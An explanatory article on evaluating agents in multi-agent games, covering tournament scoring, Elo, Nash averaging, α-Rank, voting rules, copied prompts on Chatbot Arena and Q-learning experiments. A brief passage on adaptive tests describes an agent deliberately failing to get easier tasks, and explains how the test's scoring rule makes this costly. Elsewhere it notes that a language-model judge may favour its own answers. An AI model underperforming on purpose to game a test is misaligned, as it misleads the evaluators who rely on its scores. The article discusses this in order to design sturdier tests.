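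Tit for Tat won Axelrod's tournament without ever outscoring the player it was facing. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it can never have defected more often than the other player. In Axelrod's scoring, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The final gap between two players is therefore 5 points for each extra time one of them defected. Tit for Tat either draws or, if the other player defects in the final round, loses by 5 points. It won because its draws were high-scoring, while programs that beat their opponents tended to do so in matches where both players scored badly.

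But this works only if enough of the others reward cooperation and punish blame. In each of two example fields, three entries play 200-round matches against each other and against copies of themselves. Both fields contain Tit for Tat and an entry that always blames. The third entry is Grim Trigger in one field and an unconditional cooperator in the other. Grim Trigger cooperates until the other player first blames, then blames forever.

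| Entry | Points when the third entry is Grim Trigger | Points when the third entry is the cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1,399 | 1,399 |
| Constant blamer | 608 | 1,404 |
| Third entry | 1,399 | 1,200 |

The constant blamer beats Tit for Tat 204 to 199 in both fields. In the first, it finishes with less than half of Tit for Tat's total. In the second, it scores 1,000 points against the cooperator and wins the tournament by 5.

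Axelrod's results contain a similar reversal. After the first tournament, Axelrod calculated that it would have been won by a more forgiving program, Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row. When it was entered in the second tournament, it came 24th of 62, because the new field included programs that probed for lenient opponents and exploited them. Tit for Tat won again. In a 2004 competition marking the tournaments' twentieth anniversary, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. Some of them then sacrificed their own scores to raise those of their teammates, and the team took the top three places. An entrant who can supply part of the population can therefore raise its own average score substantially.

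### Language models in the same game

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put language models into tournaments of this kind and let the population evolve. Most tournaments began with 24 agents, made up of two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from OpenAI. After each phase, they multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, rounded the result, and adjusted the total back to 24. This is close to the multiplying rule above, with stronger selection. They also varied the chance that a match would end after each round, since players have less reason to cooperate if they may never meet again.

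| Language models | Chance of ending after each round | Most numerous in the fifth phase |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (6 copies) |
| Older | 25% | Tit for Tat (3) |
| Newer | 10% | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer | 25% | None (all still had 2) |
| Newer | 75% | Gemini (16) |

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats its last move if the move earned 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches. The Bayesian agent works out which of four simple strategies the other player is most likely using and picks the best reply to it.

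The two tournaments with a 10% chance of ending differed only in which language models took part, and those models made up 4 of the 24 agents at the start. Yet Win-Stay, Lose-Shift finished first in one and didn't grow in the other. Payne and Alloui-Cros connect this with the newer Gemini model, which cooperated with Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in 79% of moves, while the older one did so in 61%. They ran each tournament only once, with matches of random length, so chance may account for some of the difference.

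The rounding also hides differences in score. A strategy with two copies has to score about 12% above the average before its number rounds up to three. The members of the population that didn't change in five phases could therefore have differed in score by several per cent throughout, even though the population may look perfectly balanced.

Another tournament kept the newer Gemini and OpenAI models and the 10% chance of ending, but replaced all the classic strategies except the Bayesian and random agents with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Among the classic strategies, OpenAI's model had done better than Gemini, growing from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two. In the new population, Gemini did better, growing from four copies to six while OpenAI's model shrank from four to three.

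With a 75% chance of ending after each round, a match lasts 1.3 rounds on average. Under this condition, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while OpenAI's model cooperated 96% of the time and had died out by the third phase. Their average scores per move were almost the same, at 2.21 and 2.17, but these averages aren't comparable because the models faced different co-agents. OpenAI's model earned its average in the first two phases, when there were still many cooperators, while Gemini's average also covers the later phases, when nearly everyone defected.

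These were small models, and current ones are far more capable. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025), language models faced a larger field of 240 classical strategies and did as well as the best of them, or in some cases better. When an opponent switched strategy mid-match, the models responded within a few rounds, which is good evidence of adaptability within this game. But the 240 strategies come from the research literature. People wrote them for the prisoner's dilemma, and the language models may have read about them.

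### Choosing co-agents for a purpose

Including every agent that a program can describe would not fully avoid favouritism, because there are infinitely many and they need unequal weights. The usual weighting favours simple agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that a test weighted this way would give high scores to agents that are very good at beating very simple opponents, even if they lose to more complex ones.

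Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo lean towards a varied sample of random agents, agents with fixed policies, learning agents and humans, with both low and high social ability. A small or uniform population encourages agents to specialise in dealing with it. Testers can also keep some co-agents out of training, as the multi-agent test suite Melting Pot does. They still have to decide how much weight to give each kind of agent and which group a "representative" sample should represent.

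Humans are the natural choice for predicting how an agent will get on with people. They are less useful as a general standard because, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue, comparison with humans can't separate agents whose levels are all far below or all far above human level. Evolved populations can in principle keep up with better agents, but they depend on arbitrary choices of starting point and update rule.

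Research on cooperation with unfamiliar partners also suggests choosing co-agents that call for different responses. This matters in ad hoc teamwork, which Stone and colleagues studied, and in zero-shot coordination, where an agent must immediately cooperate with partners it has never trained with. ZSC-Eval, an evaluation toolkit for zero-shot coordination, generates many candidate partners and selects those for which an agent's best responses differ most.

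The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why this is better than just picking partners that behave differently. An unconditional cooperator, a constant blamer and a coin-tosser behave very differently, but the best reply to all three is to blame in every round, since none of them reacts to the other player's moves. An agent that always blames would therefore get the highest possible score without having to tell them apart. Replacing the blamer and the coin-tosser with a copier makes the test harder, because the best reply to a copier over a long game is to cooperate.

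A test with equal numbers of cooperators and copiers rewards an agent for finding out which kind of partner it has. Always blaming and always cooperating both average 1/3. A better agent blames once, then cooperates in the next round and watches what the other player does in that round. If the other player blames, it is a copier, and the agent cooperates from then on; if the other player cooperates, the agent can blame it forever. The experiment takes a few rounds at most, which don't affect a long-run average, so this agent gets 1 from the cooperator and 1/3 from the copier, an average of 2/3.

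The other agents must require different best replies, and the agent must also be able to find out which one it needs. Suppose Grim Trigger replaces the copier. The best reply to it is also to cooperate, but until somebody blames it, it behaves exactly like an unconditional cooperator, and blaming it once to find out ruins the rest of the match. An agent that never blames gets 1/3 against both, while one that blames gets 1 against the cooperator and at most −1/3 against Grim Trigger. So blaming is better if cooperators make up more than half the population, and cooperating is better if they make up less. Skill at reading the other player doesn't help here, and the highest score goes to the agent whose policy happens to suit the weights the tester chose.

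## Can an average score rank agents?

Average scores always rank agents, though some or all may tie. The ranking may not match who beats whom, and adding a second copy of one agent to the population can change the ranking. Rock-paper-scissors shows both problems. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another always chooses paper and a third always chooses scissors, with a win scoring 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

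| Evaluated agent | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three average 0, although every match between two different players has a winner.

### Telling agents apart

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define two measures of how well a testbed distinguishes agents. Fine discrimination is the weighted share of line-up patterns in which two evaluated agents get different rewards when placed in the same slot with the same co-agents. Coarse discrimination averages each agent's rewards over all the patterns, then compares the averages. Both measures cover every pair of evaluated agents and every slot.

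In rock-paper-scissors, the three players each get a different reward against any given co-agent, so fine discrimination is 1, but their average rewards are equal, so coarse discrimination is 0.

Coarse discrimination can also be higher than fine discrimination. Suppose two agents earn the same reward with nine of ten equally weighted co-agents, and one earns 0.01 more with the tenth. If any difference counts as 1, fine discrimination is 1/10 and coarse discrimination is 1. If the tester uses the size of the difference instead, both measures are 0.001, which describes the two agents better.

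A poor choice of co-agents can make agents impossible to tell apart by their average scores. In matching pennies, for example, every agent averages 0 against co-agents that choose heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. No population of co-agents can separate every pair of different agents in matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma or predator-prey, because at least two will always have the same average score.

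### Putting three agents in order

Telling agents apart doesn't establish which is better. To test whether agents can be ranked, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo take three evaluated agents and have them meet in pairs, in two given slots of the same game. Strict grading is the weighted share of cases in which the three can be ordered so that each agent earns less than every agent after it. Partial grading also accepts equal rewards.

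Rock, paper and scissors score 0 on both, because whichever player comes last in the line loses to one of the others. In a football league, two teams may draw whenever they meet, while a third regularly beats one of them and loses to the other. The draw rules out a strict order, but the teams still have a partial order, with the third team in the middle.

Teammates always receive identical rewards, so they can never be in strict order. This limits strict grading in predator-prey, which has one prey and three predators. There are 12 ways to choose one slot for the lower-ranked agent and another for the higher-ranked one. In six of them, both agents are predators and therefore teammates. The other six can all produce a strict order, so the highest possible value for strict grading is 6/12 = 1/2.

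For partial grading, the six pairs of predator slots always count as ordered, so the value is never below 1/2. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo take this minimum as a sign that the game is good for classifying agents, even though it comes entirely from ties between teammates, which are not evidence of any agent's ability.

Grading can also produce an order among agents that behave identically. If three agents always show heads in matching pennies, whoever is the mismatcher loses. Any order of the three therefore passes the test when the lower-ranked agent is always the mismatcher, and no order passes when the lower-ranked agent is always the matcher. Strict grading is therefore 1/2, although the result depends only on which slots the agents take. Requiring the same order to hold under both slot assignments would remove the error.

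### How a copy creates a winner

Suppose a second rock player joins the population, and the tester again gives every player equal weight. Rock's total weight rises to 1/2, and paper and scissors have 1/4 each.

- Paper scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0.25.
- Rock scores 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × 1 = 0.
- Scissors scores 1/2 × (−1) + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = −0.25.

The extra rock has made paper the winner, although no player has changed its behaviour. An extra paper would have made scissors the winner, and an extra scissors would have made rock the winner. Coarse discrimination between the three kinds of player has risen from 0 to 1, so a tester who relied on it would prefer the population with the extra rock.

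### Elo ratings

The best-known alternative to a plain average is the rating system that Arpad Elo designed for chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives the predicted chance that player i beats player j:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Here r_i and r_j are the two ratings. Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. After a match, the winner gains 16 or 32 points multiplied by its predicted chance of losing, and the loser drops by the same amount. Beating a stronger player therefore earns more points, so these ratings, unlike plain averages, can compare players who have faced different opponents.

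*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Very different results can have the same totals. With one player of each kind, rock, paper and scissors get equal ratings, which predict a 50% chance of winning each match, even though the same player wins every time a given pair meets. With a second rock, paper is rated about 92 points above rock, and rock about 92 above scissors. These ratings predict that paper will beat scissors 74% of the time, but paper always loses to scissors.

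Cycles also occur among real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the Go program Zen with two versions of AlphaGo, one using a network that evaluates positions and the other a network that proposes moves. The evaluating version beat the proposing version in 70% of games, the proposing version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the evaluating version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. An extended version of Elo, which gives each player extra numbers to represent cyclic advantages, predicted the right winner in all three.

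Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that the extension doesn't solve the problem of copies. They also show that copies can distort ordinary Elo ratings when there is no cycle. In their example, A beats B in 55% of matches, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. With a single B, the ratings predict that A will beat C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, this falls to about 63%, because most results now come from close matches against B.

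### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose removing the effect of copies by using a game to set the weights. Two imaginary players each choose a mix of agents, aiming to beat the other's mix. The payoff is the logarithm of the odds of winning, which is 0 for an even match and about 4.6 for a 99% chance. The weights come from a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. An agent's Nash average is its average payoff against that mix.

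The equilibrium mix serves the same purpose as the agent weights in the 2014 definition, except that the tester doesn't choose it. In a cycle of three agents that each beat the next 99% of the time, each agent gets a weight of 1/3. If a copy of one agent is added, the two copies get 1/6 each and the others keep 1/3. Every agent scores 0 with or without the copy, whereas a plain average of the same payoffs would give one agent 1.15 and another −1.15 once the copy is added.

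A small change in the results can change the weights sharply. In one of the paper's examples, X beats Y in about 82% of matches, Y beats Z equally often, and X and Z are almost even. If Z has the slightest edge over X, the three form a cycle and all have a Nash average of 0. If X has the slightest edge instead, X is favored against both others and gets all the weight. Y's score then drops to −1.5, although Y's results have not changed and its plain average is still close to 0.

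The method can also weight tasks, by letting one player choose a mix of agents and the other choose the tasks hardest for that mix. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games and found that human players tied with the best programs. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs. But all agents given any weight in an equilibrium have the same score, so the tie doesn't mean that they were equally good at the games.

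When Lanctot and colleagues ran Nash averaging on eight Atari programs, it gave weight to only four of the 54 games and ranked four programs joint first. When they added human scores and a random agent, the method again gave weight to four games, but only Breakout was among the original four. The scores also had to be on a common scale, because otherwise a skiing game with very large negative scores would have received all the weight.

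### α-Rank

Finding and choosing an equilibrium becomes much harder with more than two players, or when the game isn't zero-sum. In 2019, Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced α-Rank, which ranks agents by simulated evolution instead. The simulation starts with a large population made up entirely of one agent. Occasionally, a copy of a different agent appears and either takes over the population or dies out. The number α controls how strongly better results favour a takeover. An agent's score is the share of time, over a very long run, that the population consists of that agent.

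When α is very large, a newcomer takes over if it beats the residents and dies out if it loses. Paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors, so each scores 1/3. The method represents the cycle accurately and always produces an answer.

But it doesn't remove the effect of copies. With a second rock, and newcomers drawn equally from the other agents, a population of scissors meets a rock twice as often as before and lasts half as long. Paper then scores 40%, and scissors and the two rocks score 20% each, so paper again ranks first.

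α-Rank also needs to know how every combination of agents would do. For 52,958 people who played the seven-player board game Diplomacy online, Lanctot and colleagues calculate that the table of results would have more than 10^32 entries.

### Votes instead of scores

Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating an evaluation as an election. Each task is a voter that ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines the rankings. In rock-paper-scissors, each co-agent can be a voter that ranks the evaluated agents by how well they do against it.

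| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | Rock | Scissors |
| Paper | Scissors | Paper | Rock |
| Scissors | Rock | Scissors | Paper |

Two of three voters prefer paper to rock, two prefer scissors to paper, and two prefer rock to scissors. So there is no Condorcet winner (a candidate that a majority prefers to each of the others).

Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which gives each candidate a probability instead of a rank. It sets the probabilities so that no other lottery over the candidates would win more votes on average. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1, and our three players get 1/3 each. Repeating the procedure without the winners produces a full ranking.

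Voting needs only rankings, so the tester doesn't have to put different games on a common scale. For example, halving all the rewards in the prisoner's dilemma can change an average score but not the votes. However, voting ignores the size of differences, so an agent that narrowly wins two tasks and fails disastrously at the third can beat a rival that does well at all three.

The tester also has to choose a voting rule. The tester may want the rule to pick the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and to ensure that an agent that wins in each of two separate groups of voters also wins when the groups are combined. No deterministic rule can guarantee both, but maximal lotteries, which assign each agent a probability of winning, can.

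On the Atari data, all nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues tried put the program Rainbow first, and only one of the eight programs changed its position relative to the others. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, GPT-4 came first under every voting rule. But Nash averaging tied GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, because it gave 86.5% of the weight to web shopping, the only task where GPT-4 was not first.

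Diplomacy provided a harder test, since players negotiate, form alliances and betray them. Lanctot and colleagues ranked players using about 28,000 games and then predicted the order of finish in 3,000 others, repeating this for 50 random splits of the data. Copeland's rule, which relies on head-to-head majorities, predicted best and was significantly better than Elo. Borda's rule, which gives points for each place in a ranking, was significantly worse than Elo. Whether voting predicts better than Elo therefore depends on the voting rule.

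### Language models and copied prompts

Copies are a practical problem when anyone can add to a test. On Chatbot Arena, people enter prompts (questions or instructions) and compare the answers of two language models. The results determine the models' Elo ratings. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) first simulated what happens when developers aim for the highest rating. Each simulated model had a level in each of several skills, and each prompt tested a mixture of those skills. In every round, the simulation added a model that would top the current ratings.

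Under Elo ratings, the models specialised in the skills that the initial prompts happened to test most. Adding prompts that best separated the existing models made this worse. With equilibrium-based ratings, the models and prompts stayed varied. This pattern held on average over 32 trials. Real developers, however, have goals besides ranking well.

Their equilibrium comes from a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, each choose a language model to answer it. The king scores between −1 and 1 depending on how much a judge prefers its model's answer over the rebel's. The rebel gets the opposite score, except that it gets −1 if it picks the same model as the king. The prompt player scores higher when the judge's preference is stronger, whichever model wins. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it from the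 equilibrium mix.

Such a game can have many equilibria, and copies can affect which one the method finds. The search starts by spreading weight evenly over each player's options, so with one prompt A and nine copies of prompt B, A would ordinarily start with only 1/10 of the weight. Liu and colleagues therefore devised a measure of spread that treats options with the same results as one, so that A starts with 1/2.

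The researchers tested the method on 17 language models and 500 prompts. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as the judge and gave eight ratings for each pair of models on each prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the models tested, and it ranked first. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which it did badly. With 250 added, it had dropped well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500.

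This is good evidence that the method resists exact copies, but poor evidence about which model was best because, as the researchers warn, a judge may favour its own answers. The guarantee doesn't extend to near-copies of prompts, but in their tests the equilibrium ranking changed gradually as they added those. They estimate that ordinary hardware can handle tens of thousands of prompts but only tens of models. At about the same time, Luke Marris and others developed a related method that avoids having to choose between equilibria.

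### The case for explicit weights

The 2014 definition allows the tester to give entrants different weights. A tester who notices two identical rocks can give them 1/6 each and restore the three-way tie. Paper won in the earlier example only because the tester weighted every entrant equally.

A larger weight on rock may also be correct. If half the players an agent will meet choose rock, paper is the best choice, and a method that reports a tie discards useful information. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo intend a co-agent's weight to express how relevant it is to the ability being measured. The number of copies of a co-agent in a collection is a poor guide to its relevance unless someone has chosen the collection to reflect that relevance.

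Equilibrium methods use the pool of entrants to set how much each co-player counts. Adding copies of an agent therefore doesn't change the ranking, but adding a new agent can. If a champion that beats everyone joins the pool, each agent's Nash average becomes its result against the champion alone. Someone who wants an agent that gets on with ordinary people would learn very little from that score. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that their method "removes control from the user", who may have good reason to want different weights.

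Researchers disagree about whether a good method should ignore copied tasks. Lanctot and colleagues think it should not, because the tester would then be unable to give one task more weight than another. In rock-paper-scissors, their voting rule ignores a second rock added as a candidate. But if the second rock is also added as a task, it gets a vote, and paper then beats rock by three votes to one and draws with scissors, so no rival can beat paper. Liu and colleagues consider protection against copied candidates alone insufficient when anyone can submit prompts.

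The two positions suit different sources of data. A rating should reflect repetition when 500 people independently ask the same question, because the repetition shows what people want from a model. It should not reflect repetition that comes from one person submitting the question 500 times to bring down a competitor. The match results are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only those results can distinguish them. A tester who knows where the prompts came from can set the weights accordingly.

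## How is the definition turned into a test that can be run?

The social intelligence score averages rewards over endless play and may cover an unlimited number of games and co-agents, so a tester has to estimate it from a limited number of episodes. Each episode is one run of one game with one line-up of agents.

### Sampling episodes

In Definition 9 of the 2014 paper, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo have the tester draw a fixed number of episodes at random. Each episode specifies an environment, a slot for the evaluated agent, a line-up pattern that fills the other slots, and a number of steps, K. The result of the test is

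estimate = Σ w × R / Σ w, summed over the episodes drawn.

Here R is the evaluated agent's expected average reward over K steps, and w is the product of the environment, slot and pattern weights in the full score formula. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate between −1 and 1, however many episodes the tester runs. For example, if an episode with weight 0.2 gives a reward of 1 and another with weight 0.1 gives −1/2, the estimate is (0.2 − 0.05) / 0.3 = 0.5.

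The sampling probabilities apply to whole sets of episodes rather than to single episodes, so the tester can require a range of difficulties or exclude sets in which all the opponents are alike. If neither the agents nor the environment involves chance, repeating an episode gives the same result, so the tester draws each one at most once.

### Weight and sampling probability

An episode's weight reflects how much it matters to the ability the tester wants to measure, while its sampling probability determines how often the tester runs it. The two can differ, because an episode that matters little may still be worth running often if its results are especially informative.

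Suppose an agent tosses a coin in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. Its expected score is 2/3 with an unconditional cooperator and −2/3 with a constant blamer. If the cooperator has a weight of 3/4 and the blamer 1/4, the agent's true score is 3/4 × 2/3 − 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/3. The table shows what a tester would get from 100 episodes, ignoring chance variation.

| Episodes with the cooperator | Episodes with the blamer | Estimate under Definition 9 | Plain average |
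|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 75 | 0 | −0.33 |

Definition 9 gives the right answer here only if the tester samples both co-agents equally. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest that the sampling probabilities could equal the weights, so the estimate approaches the true score quickly. But the weights then enter their formula twice, which produces the 0.53 in the second row. A plain average would be correct in that case. Dividing each episode's weight by its sampling probability, a standard correction in statistics, gives 0.33 in all three rows.

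### When one slot is enough

In a symmetric game, an agent's reward depends on what everyone does but not on which slot each agent occupies, so the tester needs to evaluate the agent in only one slot. The prisoner's dilemma is symmetric, but matching pennies is not because its two players have opposite goals.

Teams make symmetry harder to define. Suppose W and X play against Y and Z. Exchanging X and Y changes who is on whose side, so the results may differ. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore consider only rearrangements that keep teammates together, such as moving Y and Z to the first two slots and W and X to the last two. They call a game symmetric if its teams are all the same size and no such rearrangement affects any agent's rewards. Predator-prey is not symmetric because one prey faces three predators. The predators also start in different corners, so even exchanging slots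 among them can affect rewards.

If only teammates are interchangeable, the tester needs to test just one slot from each team. Either shortcut also requires pattern weights that don't depend on position. For example, if the strongest co-agent always plays in slot 2, an agent tested in slot 1 plays with different co-agents than an agent tested in slot 2, even in a symmetric game.

### Error and time

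Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define a test's error as the average squared difference between the estimate and the true score over many repetitions of the test. It has two parts:

test error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average estimate and the true score. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average.

Short episodes can bias the measured score. A constant blamer's true score against a copier is −1/3, but its good first round raises the average to −0.2 over ten rounds. Running more ten-round matches doesn't help, because they all give −0.2. In a 100-round match, the average is −0.32.

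An agent that plays matching pennies by tossing a coin has a true score of 0, and estimates of its score are unbiased because they average 0. But an estimate from one ten-round match has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Averaging 100 matches reduces this to about 0.03.

The paper suggests measuring a test's reliability as e^(−test error), where 1 is perfect, and defines efficiency as reliability divided by time. More or longer episodes improve reliability but take more time. The efficiency ratio favours tests that are much too short. For the coin-tosser, a one-round test has an error of 1 and a reliability of 0.37, while a 100-round test has a reliability of 0.99. The one-round test therefore has an efficiency of 0.37 per round, against 0.01 for the 100-round test, even though a single round always gives 1 or −1 and the true score is 0.

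This reliability measure can also give a useless test a high value. If every agent's true score lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a test that always returns 0 has a reliability of at least 0.99, even though it can't tell the agents apart.

The 2016 thesis uses a more practical standard. In its test, 100 line-ups of Q-learning agents with randomly chosen settings play for ten steps, and the thesis correlates their results with those they should get on average. A correlation of 0.7 counts as reliable, and a game that reaches it in fewer than 20 repetitions counts as efficient.

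| Game | Correlation after one run | Repetitions needed to reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.18 | 1,866 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.21 | 13 |

The correlations after one repetition are similar, but the one for matching pennies is probably due to chance. If errors are independent between repetitions, a correlation that takes 1,866 repetitions to reach 0.7 should be only about 0.02 after one. Matching pennies probably needs so many repetitions because the learners' true averages are all close to 0, so nearly all the variation in a short match is random.

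### Adapting the test to the agent

A tester can save time by using earlier results to choose the next episode. Definition 9 doesn't allow this, because it treats episodes as independent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already designed an adaptive test of general intelligence, which they called an "anytime" test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still get a score.

The test starts with one of the simplest environments, which the agent plays for a microsecond. After each environment, the test multiplies the complexity level by 1 + reward/2 and the playing time by 1.5, then moves on to an environment that is new to the agent. An agent that earns 0.6 at level 10 moves up to level 13. If it then earns −0.4, it drops to level 10.4. The playing time reaches about one second after 34 environments. The final score is the agent's average reward across all the environments.

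Adaptive tests for people usually start at medium difficulty and use earlier candidates' results to determine how hard each question is. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe start at the lowest difficulty because they make no assumptions about the agent's ability or speed. They calculate complexity from a description of the environment.

They also wanted to prevent an agent from deliberately failing to get easier environments. If a tiny loss were enough to move down a level, an agent could alternate between a reward of 1 and a reward just below 0, and average almost 1/2. Under their rule, an agent that has just earned 1 must accept a reward of −2/3 to return to its previous level, which reduces the average to 1/6.

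A remaining difficulty with the score is that once an agent reaches a level where its successes and failures balance, its average reward there will be low, however high the level is. The level would then be more informative about the agent's ability than the average reward, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe don't intend the level as a separate measure of intelligence.

To adapt a social test, the tester would also need ratings for the co-agents, and would have to treat teammates and opponents differently.

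### Learners that kept a table

In their 2012 experiments, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues turned a solitary test into a social one. They generated 100 networks of nine cells, where Good and Evil left the rewards as before. A reward lost half its value at each step until an agent took it.

The three learning algorithms are Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning. SARSA is a variant of Q-learning that takes the agent's next action into account, and QV-learning also keeps an estimate of how good each situation is. The table below shows their results and the largest number of arrangements they might have to store if each agent and object can be in any of the nine cells.

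| Agents in the space | Possible arrangements | Steps | Average reward of the learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner | 729 | 10,000 | Near 0.5 |
| Three learners | 59,049 | 100,000 | Near 0.2 for Q-learning and SARSA, about 0.1 for QV-learning |
| Three learners and a random agent | 531,441 | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |

In the most crowded of these settings, a learner had time to see less than 2% of the possible arrangements, and it had to try several actions in each. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with algorithms that build a model of the environment, or that apply what they learn in one arrangement to similar ones. These might do much better, so the collapse may be limited to learners that keep tables. The researchers had also tuned each algorithm in the solitary version, so its parameters may not have suited the social one.

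They then made the game cooperative by giving every agent the average of all the agents' rewards. With the random agent present, the results were worse than under competition. They attributed this to shared rewards giving a learner only weak evidence about its own actions. Without the random agent, sharing rewards improved the results slightly. SARSA improved most, followed by Q-learning.

The runs without the random agent were ten times longer, which may explain why pooling helped there, as the learners may have needed the extra time to work out the effects of their own actions. Pooling also removes the penalty for sending agents to different cells, since a reward counts for everyone regardless of who collects it.

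In another experiment, two Q-learning agents competed as a team against two SARSA agents for 100,000 steps. Neither team was significantly better, but within each team one member typically earned about 0.13 and the other almost nothing. These figures must be what each agent collected individually, since teammates received the same pooled reward.

The researchers say the weaker member's role is unclear. It may not have had a distinct role. They plotted the better result in each team as one line and the worse as another, instead of following the same two agents throughout. If they sorted the results separately for each network, two equally good agents with variable results would also appear as a strong member and a weak one.

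Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated the complexity of each network by compressing its description together with the movement pattern of Good and Evil. Q-learning and SARSA did very well in the simplest networks, even with other agents present. The researchers conclude that the complexity of the environment and the disturbance from other agents add up. The strong performance in simple networks also fits the explanation based on table size, because simple movement patterns produce fewer arrangements to learn.

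### Four motives in the prisoner's dilemma

The 2016 thesis tests whether putting agents in the same team favours cooperative ones. It compares a random agent with four copies of Q-learning that differ only in what they try to increase:

- Selfish: its own individual reward
- Communal: its team's average reward
- Merciful: the lowest individual reward in its team
- Harmful: its own reward minus the total reward of agents in other teams

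These five agents are also the population, and all line-ups have equal weight. With three slots, each evaluated agent has only 75 combinations of slot and pattern, so the experiment can cover them all without sampling. The agents in each line-up train together before the evaluation, so the scores measure how well a learning method does with co-agents it has had time to adapt to, rather than with unfamiliar ones.

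The first game is a prisoner's dilemma with three players. Each player's individual reward depends on how many of the others keep quiet.

| Other two players | Player keeps quiet | Player blames |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep quiet | 7 | 9 |
| One keeps quiet | 3 | 5 |
| Neither keeps quiet | 0 | 1 |

Blaming always gives a higher individual reward than keeping quiet. But each player receives its team's average reward, which can reverse the incentive. If all three players are on one team and keep quiet, they each get 7. If one blames, the average falls to (9 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 5. The agents trained for 500 steps and then played for another 500, and the scores are averages over 200 repetitions.

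| Agent | One team of three | Two against one | Three separate players | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.30 | 3.42 | 2.11 | 3.28 |
| Selfish | 4.02 | 3.52 | 2.99 | 3.51 |
| Communal | 5.16 | 3.86 | 3.03 | 4.02 |
| Merciful | 5.21 | 3.96 | 3.04 | 4.07 |
| Harmful | 4.05 | 3.42 | 2.95 | 3.47 |

Communal's lead over Selfish shrinks from 1.14 in a single team to 0.34 in the mixed arrangement and 0.04 when everyone plays separately, so changing the teams has the intended effect in this game. Even the random agent beats Selfish in the single team, because it keeps quiet half the time.

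When everyone plays separately, an agent's team reward is its own reward, so the Selfish, Communal and Merciful learners are identical. Their scores still range from 2.99 to 3.04, which gives a rough measure of the noise. The thesis ranks Harmful below them in this arrangement, but the gap between Harmful and Selfish is smaller than that spread, so it may be due to chance.

### The same agents in a space and a chase

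The second game uses the space with Good and Evil, reduced to six cells, and has one to three agents. The agents trained for 10,000 steps and were then evaluated over another 10,000.

| Agent | Alone | Team of two | Two rivals | Team of three | Two against one | Three rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Selfish | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
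| Communal | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Merciful | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Harmful | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Selfish does better than the team-minded agents, Communal and Merciful, in the team of three, because its own reward gives it a clearer signal of which actions work. Merciful does badly in teams partly because it tries to raise the lowest reward, which it can do little about when its teammate is the random agent. The random agent benefits most from teams. With one co-agent, it averages −0.08 as a rival and 0.21 as a teammate, because a teammate receives half of what its partner collects.

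The explanation in the thesis is that agents in this space gain little from interacting, so rearranging the teams can't reward them for interacting well. Selfish has the highest overall score at 0.43, followed by Communal at 0.42, Harmful at 0.41 and Merciful at 0.39. About a third of Selfish's total comes from the version where it is alone, although the thesis's definition requires at least two slots. Leaving that version out wouldn't change the order.
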